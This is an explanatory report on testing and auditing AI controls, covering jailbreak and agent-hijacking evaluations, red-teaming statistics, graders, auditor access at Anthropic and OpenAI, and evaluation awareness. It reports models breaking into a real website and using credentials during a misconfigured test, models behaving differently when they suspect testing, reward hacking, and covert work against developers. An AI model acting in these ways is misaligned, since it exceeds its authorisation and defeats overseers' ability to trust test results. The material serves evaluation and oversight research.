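A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only in relation to a threat model, which must also define what counts as a successful attack. For the refund agent, the tester might imitate a customer who exaggerates a complaint, or a fraudster who opens many chats and tells friends what works. An employee who can edit the payment software is a different threat, so the tester would need a separate test for it.

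Test results depend heavily on how many times the tester tries each attack. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, hid malicious instructions in data that an agent would read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

Comparisons between attack methods can mislead if the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second was scored on a single answer. An attack that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better. Likewise,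 a test that allowed one attempt per attack would make the refund agent look safer than it is.

### Building the cases

Ordinary cases can come from past claims, with customers' personal details removed. They should include amounts just below, at and just above $200, where mistakes are likely. Finding the right test data was a major challenge for 13 of the 17 participants in Singapore's assurance pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

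Hostile test cases should cover several different ways of defeating the control, because a few distinct attacks are more useful than many rewordings of the same one.

Some test cases don't test what they were written to test. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of attacks on chatbots. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A tester of the refund agent would make the same mistake by counting a $250 refund as a failure when a supervisor had properly approved it.

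The tester also needs to hold back some cases for the final measurement. Testers adjust an attack until it works on the cases they are using, so its success on those cases overstates how well it works in general. NAAIMES calls reusing the same data for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the related work of drawing out a model's abilities. CAISI avoided it by developing attacks on one set of tasks and measuring them on another.

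### Choosing the methods

No single method covers the whole control, which includes software, a language model and a human supervisor.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration inspection | Compares the live limits, tools and instructions with the policy | Whether the limit exists and where | Ways around it |
| Log sampling | Reads a random sample of past conversations | How often the agent broke a rule with real customers | Attacks nobody has tried yet |
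| Benchmark run | Runs a fixed set of prepared cases | How versions or suppliers compare | Weaknesses outside the set |
| Manual red-teaming | Has experts improvise attacks | New kinds of failure | How common the failure would be in use |
| Automated red-teaming | Has software generate and refine attacks | Weaknesses that take many attempts to find | Situations its designers didn't consider |
| Replication | Reruns the supplier's tests | Whether the reported results hold up | Whether the tests were any good |
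| Planted errors | Mixes faulty claims into the supervisor's queue | How many errors the supervisor catches | Errors of a kind nobody planted |

A computer can check every payment in the ledger against the $200 limit, so that check doesn't require log sampling. Sampling is useful for questions that require someone to read the conversation, such as whether the agent properly verified a customer's identity. The tester, not the retailer, should draw the sample. A second sample of long chats and near-limit refunds can find more problems, but its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, so the tester should keep the two results separate. A tester also can't sample conversations that the retailer never recorded, and Verma and colleagues list poor logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

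The tester can plant errors to check how carefully the supervisor reads, because a record of approvals reveals little about this. Over a month, the tester might mix 20 faulty claims with 400 genuine ones. Some of the faulty claims would have receipts for the wrong order, and others would be for more than the customer paid. Someone has to stop the payment if the supervisor approves one. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The test will overstate the supervisor's performance if they know it is happening, if the planted errors are unusually obvious, or if there are too many of them, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

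Testers can easily calculate an error rate from the wrong set of items. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test of an automated checker that used 209 deliberately broken items and 62 sound ones. The checker accepted none of the broken items. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 items to calculate an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. An outside reviewer found the mistake: only a broken item can be wrongly accepted, so the correct limit was 1.8%. For the supervisor, the error rate should likewise be calculated from the 20 planted errors, not the 420 claims.

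### How much depends on the tester

The best evidence on this comes from CAISI's work with Britain's AI Security Institute. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, resisted existing hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. The two organizations then developed attacks specifically for the new model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A tester who used only the existing attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly robust.

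*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time, although the defences had almost never failed in fixed tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

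The effort needed to break a control is therefore more informative than whether someone can break it, because someone nearly always can. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two models released only six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as the other's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says it takes about 30 minutes to break the safeguards on some providers' latest models and about five hours on others. A retailer could use such a figure, since a fraudster might not spend five hours to steal $700.

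Software can now do much of the attacking. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of hijacking scenarios, though it notes that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that the software misses. Singapore's pilot used a similar approach on Changi Airport's public chatbot, which is fairly close to the refund agent. In AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the Paris firm PRISM Eval tested the chatbot with a tool that wrote hostile prompts and refined them based on the results.

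Results from human and automated attacks are hard to compare directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that the average for human attackers includes many beginners, while software may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do. A report should therefore state who attacked, for how long and with what tools.

Testers should also give some evidence that they were capable of finding a weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, a system the tester already knows to be unsafe. For the refund agent, this could be a copy with the payment cap removed. If the testers can't get $900 out of that copy, their failure to get it out of the real agent is very little evidence that the cap works.

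Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, gives a useful way to weigh a failed attack. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, it would fail against only 15% of them, and a failure would divide those odds by only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones.

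### Grading the results

The payment ledger shows whether the agent paid too much. Checking whether the agent made a misleading promise or revealed that a customer was under suspicion requires judgment, and testers often use another language model for this.

Wan and colleagues gave eight automated graders the same answers from two small open models under attack. For 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The same two graders also gave opposite results on which model was weaker, although the human labels showed little difference between the models. One grader had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the other had flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs. The scoring rule also changed the results. For one grader with a five-point scale, the attack success rate was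 1.3% when only the top score counted as a success and 4.6% when a score of three was enough. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grading errors:

*measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of good results wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))*

Suppose the refund agent misleads customers in 1% of test conversations. The grader catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations. The measured rate will be about 2.8%, nearly three times the true one. If the agent misled customers in 10% of conversations, the measured rate would be 9.8%, close to the true one. False alarms distort the measured rate most when failures are rare, as they should be if the control works.

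People can remove false alarms by reading every conversation the grader flags. They also need to read a sample of the conversations it passes to estimate how many failures it misses. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, the true failure rate could be up to 25% higher than the maximum calculated by assuming perfect grading.

Someone should also read the transcripts to check why the agent passed. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some cybersecurity test problems by finding the answers online. The refund agent might refuse a $900 refund only because the dummy payment system was down. It might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

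### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the agent makes no excess refund in 3,000 trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces this use of the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

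With 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%, so a control that passed every trial could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. That rate may be tolerable for a refund agent but not for software that controls a drug pump.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. But if the tester had 60 ideas and wrote 50 variants of each, the variants of one idea may well succeed or fail together. Kaur corrects for this in a standard way, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per idea and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. The correction is approximate, but it shows how quickly correlated results reduce the amount of evidence.

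| 3,000 clean trials | Worth roughly | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3,000 trials | 0.1% |
| 60 ideas, variants weakly related (*ρ* = 0.1) | 510 trials | 0.6% |
| 60 ideas, variants always agree (*ρ* = 1) | 60 trials | 5% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), for example, reports a test with no false alarms in 54 combinations of component and operating condition, which put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 5.4%. But the combinations came from only 20 independent components, and counting components instead raised the bound to 13.9%. By the same arithmetic, the supervisor who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing almost 14% of such errors.

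Improvised red-teaming yields even fewer independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages depend on each other. If five separate experts all fail to get past the control, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such expert would succeed is about 45%.

A bigger problem is that the tester invents hostile cases rather than sampling them at random from real use. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the population from which the trials were sampled. If the tester reads 300 conversations chosen at random from last quarter's 40,000 and finds no skipped identity checks, the bound of 1% applies to that quarter, and allows up to about 400 skipped checks. But if five attacks in 100 succeed, this doesn't mean that the agent will overpay 5% of customers, most of whom aren't attacking it. If no attacks succeed, this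 doesn't establish any upper limit on the failure rate in real use, because every failure might involve a kind of request that the tester never tried.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. Those queries represent everyday use, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the attack prompts with. Real attackers would also change the failure rate over time, because a fraudster who finds a gap can use it repeatedly.

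Clean results are still useful. About 300 independent trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% at the usual 95% level, so the retailer can check for common faults, such as miscalculated refunds, with relatively little testing. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For failures that rare, a hard limit in the payment software, which an engineer can inspect line by line, is probably better evidence than any number of test conversations.

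### Writing the report

The report on the refund agent should give readers enough detail to work out what the result covers. Besides the version, tools and permissions that AIUC would list, it should give the claim, the assumed attacker, the hours and attempts spent, the number of separate ideas, the failures, and how often the grader agreed with people. Developers currently report much less. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how closely the trials were related.

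An average can hide the most important finding. CAISI's 57% figure includes both attacks that made an agent send a harmless email and attacks that made it run a malicious program. In Singapore's pilot, AI Verify Foundation notes that an error in a single detail, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, could invalidate an otherwise good summary. The tester of the refund agent should report a $900 payment separately from a rude reply.

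The tester could defend a conclusion like this: "Three experienced testers spent ten days attacking version 4.2 through the customer chat and did not obtain more than $200 on any order. They broke a deliberately weakened copy within two hours." This is more useful to a customer than "3,000 attacks, no failures", though less impressive in an advertisement. The tester should give the details of any successful attack to the retailer privately, because others could use them to commit fraud.

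### Repair and retest

Suppose the testers obtained $900 by having the agent issue several vouchers on one order. The retailer could add a sentence to the agent's instructions or a cap on total vouchers to the software. Either repair would probably stop the original attack, so besides repeating it, the tester should try variations and look for ways around the repair. The tester should also rerun the ordinary cases, because a repair that blocks every voucher would protect the retailer's money but refuse customers who should get one.

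Grading errors can also mislead the tester after a repair. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader that is 80% accurate on two systems could report failure rates of 60% and 46% when the true rate is 50% for both, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. If the repair also makes the agent's replies longer or more apologetic, the grader may report an improvement that hasn't happened. The tester should therefore compare the grader's results with human judgments again.

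A model update can make the test result out of date, even if the retailer changes nothing. Rerunning the old tests isn't enough, since the upgraded Claude model resisted old attacks but not new ones. The old attacks most worth keeping are probably those that beat the more robust models. In the competition data, these often worked on weaker models too, while attacks that beat weaker models worked on the more robust ones much less often.

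Some evidence remains valid after an update. If the payment software enforces the $200 limit and nobody has changed that software, the earlier inspection of the limit still holds when the language model is replaced. The results for promises, identity checks and vouchers depend on the model, so those tests need repeating. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates tests of a system's outputs from tests of components such as input filters, which makes it easier to see which tests to repeat. The retailer could reasonably run a fixed set of cases after every change and pay for a new hostile testing campaign when the model, the tools or the agent's permissions change.

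### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a prototype for a wider assessment, which covers the organisation as well as the system. It has four parts. A chart shows who is responsible at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch. An interview guide has questions for everyone from senior leaders to the people the system affects. The assessor uses a scoring table to rate the process and its outcomes at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template to turn the scores into a report with recommendations. The assessor is also supposed to collect the data, code, models and documents.

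The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. The others range from failing to meet basic industry expectations to meeting best practice.

The team tried the prototype on two real systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. Through the interviews, they learned of problems they could not have found by attacking the software. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and one designer described it as "something that no one was asking for". A staff member who used the housing system said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects on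 people.

But the team collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the pilots tested only the half of the prototype that relies on interviews. On the prototype's scale, both systems would arguably have received the lowest grade, for inadequate access. Six experts in auditing and governance also reviewed the design after a ten-minute presentation, and most thought it comprehensive and usable. None of them had used it, and the researchers had recruited them largely through professional contacts.

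The prototype is therefore better evidence for interviewing people early than for any method of testing controls. One of the experts interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

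## How much access do testers need, and how sure can their conclusions be?

A tester who can only send messages to a model can show that a safeguard fails, but can rarely show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its developer reported every bad result. Those conclusions require access to the model's inner workings, the company's records and its staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, on quite different terms. These assessors may see much more than they can publish, so readers can't be as sure of the conclusions as the assessors are. Wider access also doesn't stop a model from identifying an interaction as a possible test.

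### What each kind of access can settle

Consider again the developer that promises its filters will block at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons.

| Access | A claim the tester can check | A claim the tester can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The system refuses these 500 requests | The model couldn't answer them without its filters |
| Interface with safeguards removed | The model can write usable instructions | The model has no dangerous ability that the tester failed to bring out |
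| Model internals | The model's reasoning mentions a test before it refuses | Staff reported every bad result |
| Training data and records | The test questions don't appear in the training data supplied | The company handed over every relevant file |
| Staff interviews | The people who ran the tests say they had enough time | The filters work |

If the system refuses a request sent through the public interface, the tester can't tell whether a filter blocked it, the model declined or the model didn't know the answer. The difference matters if a criminal might get round the filter or steal the model. Some developers also share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

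Model internals include the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it handles a request) and the unedited reasoning it writes before it answers. A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it can do what it previously refused to do.

Even with access to the weights, testers learn little about how the company behaves. Its records might show that staff ran the filter test six times and reported the best result. An auditor might learn in an interview about a seventh run that nobody filed. Interviews are weak evidence about the filter itself, but they can help an auditor work out which records to ask for.

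### Why the interface isn't enough

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that these sources rarely reveal the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, couldn't set an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). Before the model's release, METR tested it through the programming interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of extra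 information from Anthropic.

Harder tasks would have helped for a while, but testers have to keep writing new ones as models improve. Testers who see only the public product also can't examine a model that only the developer's staff use, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

Interface tests are still useful for disproving a safety claim, and an expert limited to a chat interface may well learn more than a novice with access to the model's weights. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

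### What developers say about secrecy and security

Anthropic accepts the case for deep access but not for full publication. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says an outsider may be unable to repeat a test if doing so would reveal company secrets or require infrastructure that the developer can't safely share.

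Testers can also be a security risk. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but an organisation that held several developers' weights would be a far more attractive target.

A badly run test can itself do damage. OpenAI describes an outside cybersecurity test in which its models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The target's invented name matched a real web address, so one model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it.

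These are good reasons to control where and how testers work, but they don't justify limiting everyone to the public interface. A tester who works in the developer's office on the developer's computers has fewer opportunities to leak anything. Illinois similarly lets a developer require auditors to review material on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive files to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise them. If the developer's own model writes the summary, though, the auditor has to trust a system that may be under examination.

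Having testers work on site protects secrets from theft, but it doesn't determine how much the testers may publish, and developers have been less willing to allow publication.

### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own assessment and may rerun its tests, review its methods or examine the whole argument that the model is safe. In robustness assessments, the assessor uses different methods, including attacks, to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. In supplementation, the assessor provides skills or staff that the developer lacks.

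For the weapons filter, a confirming assessor might rerun the 500 requests behind the 99% claim. A robustness assessor would write new attacks. A supplementary assessor might be a virologist who helps the developer write better questions.

The distinction helps readers interpret claims that "third parties assessed" a model. On the four-step scale, rerunning tests and attacking the system count as outside testing (step 4), but reviewing methods or arguments is only step 3. An assessment the developer controls is still first-party, even if the virologist does excellent work.

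The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test, and that safety documents describe how a system should work, which may not be how it works under stress. But its report describes what member companies do or consider doing, "where appropriate", and doesn't set a minimum. A developer could therefore choose the least demanding kind of review and still accurately call it a third-party assessment.

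### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines all the relevant systems, processes and risks across the company. The third column below applies the levels to the weapons filter.

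| Level | What it requires | What the auditor might detect | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on the company | The filter fails on the system supplied for testing | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of company-wide risks | Staff use a version of the model with no filter | A near-term goal |
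| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | The company's test records don't match what its systems did | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The company forged its test logs | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels need new techniques and new ways of organising audits, so they call for research and early pilots.

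An AAL describes the evidence behind an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The scale is useful because a claim such as "the filter blocks 99% of requests" is much better supported when the auditor chose the requests and read the internal logs than when the auditor received only a test account and a slide deck.

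AAL-4 is extremely ambitious. Even the "reasonable assurance" that accountants provide leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion, and many financial audits have failed to detect clever fraud. Until AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible, an audit will protect the public much better against a careless developer than against one determined to deceive its auditor.

The proposal also says that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer retrained its filter in March, a conclusion from February would no longer count. This would be much stricter than a 12-month certificate. Several contributors work for organisations that do assessments, including METR and AIUC, so they have a commercial or professional interest in demand for audits.

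### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes this access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

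Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. They do work closely with the company, as resident examiners do, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation and don't have a bank examiner's legal right of access.

The assessment had begun before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

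METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question nobody could have answered with only chat access to the models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Even with access, METR could give only a rough answer. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR wouldn't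 have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert who saw it might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

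Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company a week later that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but wouldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information either. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

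Anthropic's refusal is understandable if the hidden passages contain training methods that competitors could copy. But the company could have considered letting a few outsiders read the report under strict conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full version of an audit even when the public gets only a summary.

METR was still able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the early warning threshold for automated research had plausibly been passed. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other internal data.

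An older review shows that an assessor's formal rights don't alone determine how much of its evidence is redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. Under the later terms METR had stronger rights, yet most of its key evidence was redacted, probably because it had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A report may therefore have no redactions only because the assessor saw nothing the company wanted to withhold.

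METR (2026) also assessed redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and judged the company's cuts on four criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons were convincing. This gives readers some protection, because an independent reviewer has seen what was removed.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It gives four assessors separate tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these tasks and quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

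Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will put six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and correct training.

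The fourth assessor, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Its staff get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-level".

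| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to internal tools, similar to the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
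| Explaining the gaps | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected theirs |

OpenAI doesn't let Transluce publish results about models it uses only internally, so the public won't learn what Transluce finds in systems that might be more capable than any on sale. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A less restrictive arrangement is possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies provided their most capable internal models, and METR published a report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose.

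The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, but OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs don't show it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to make a statement, but not what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing unverified claims as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

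Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) wanted assessors to have more contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a serious complaint might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

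Under the Frontier Model Forum's categories, Transluce's review is mainly confirmation, and METR's search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed is closer to robustness. Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, looks like supplementation because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

OpenAI's principles also include having time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible if a report describes an attack that anyone could copy. But the longer the delay, the longer customers rely on a system whose developer knows it is faulty.

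It is too early to judge what these pilots will produce, because Transluce planned to start in early December and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027.

### When the model suspects a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. The cars passed the official test even though its instruments correctly recorded what came out of the exhaust. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

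Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, because tests often have telltale features such as invented company names, dummy money or a safe left unlocked. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In related work, they found that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what a user asked for as reinforcement learning continues.

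How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters depends on when and how often it arises. In a hypothetical alignment evaluation, the model's reasoning might mention the possibility of a test in 96% of runs.

That figure alone wouldn't mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A person who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may treat every customer equally well. How often the model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. If it does so in 96% of real conversations too, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. If the rate is only 2%, the model can distinguish tests from real conversations, and the tests mostly measure how it behaves when it suspects one.

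Suppose a tester runs 500 independent trials without a failure. By the calculation in the previous section, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in similar trials is about 0.6%. But if the model wrote in 480 of those trials (96%) that it suspected a test, only the other 20 can show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. For those 20 trials, the upper bound is about 14%. Even that bound is too low if the model suspected a test in some of the 20 without writing it down.

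More trials of the same kind would help only slowly. The tester would need about 7,500 trials to get 300 in which the model showed no suspicion, and those 300 might be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler.

Deeper access helps with part of this. An assessor who can read the model's unedited reasoning can count how often it says it suspects a test, and one with access to its activations can look for signs of suspicion that it didn't write down. Apollo plans to investigate whether reasoning about subverting safeguards would be detectable. Records of real use are probably the best comparison for test results, as road tests were for diesel cars, but they may not include rare failures, and privacy rules may limit who can read them.

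Developers could also make the problem harder to see. If they train a model not to mention tests, the 96% might fall to 10% even though the model still suspects it is being tested just as often. An assessor would therefore need the training records as well as the model to know whether a lower figure reflects less suspicion.

How much a buyer can rely on a certificate based on behaviour depends on which control it covers. A certificate that a model won't deceive its users holds only if the model acts the same way when it thinks nobody is checking, and a clean set of tests is weak evidence of that if the model suspected it was being tested in nearly all of them. But if payment software enforces the retailer's $200 refund limit, it will reject a $900 payment whether or not the model suspects a test, so a buyer can rely on a test of that limit much more than on a test of the agent's honesty.

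## Who may act as an independent tester, and who checks the testers?

In most places, anyone can sell AI testing and call it independent. The EU designates notified bodies to assess some AI systems. From 2029, California will require AI auditors to register before doing certain work, but it won't require them to prove any skill at testing. International rules for certifiers are stricter, but they apply to people who examine how a company manages AI and may never have attacked a model. Rules on independence mostly cover financial ties and employment, and rarely address who may publish the results or whose AI the tester uses to get them.

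### Six ways to depend on a client

If the supplier of the refund agent hires a firm to test the agent, the firm could depend on the supplier in six ways. The final text of AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, deals with some of them (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| Kind of dependence | How it could distort the test | AB 1405's rule for registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
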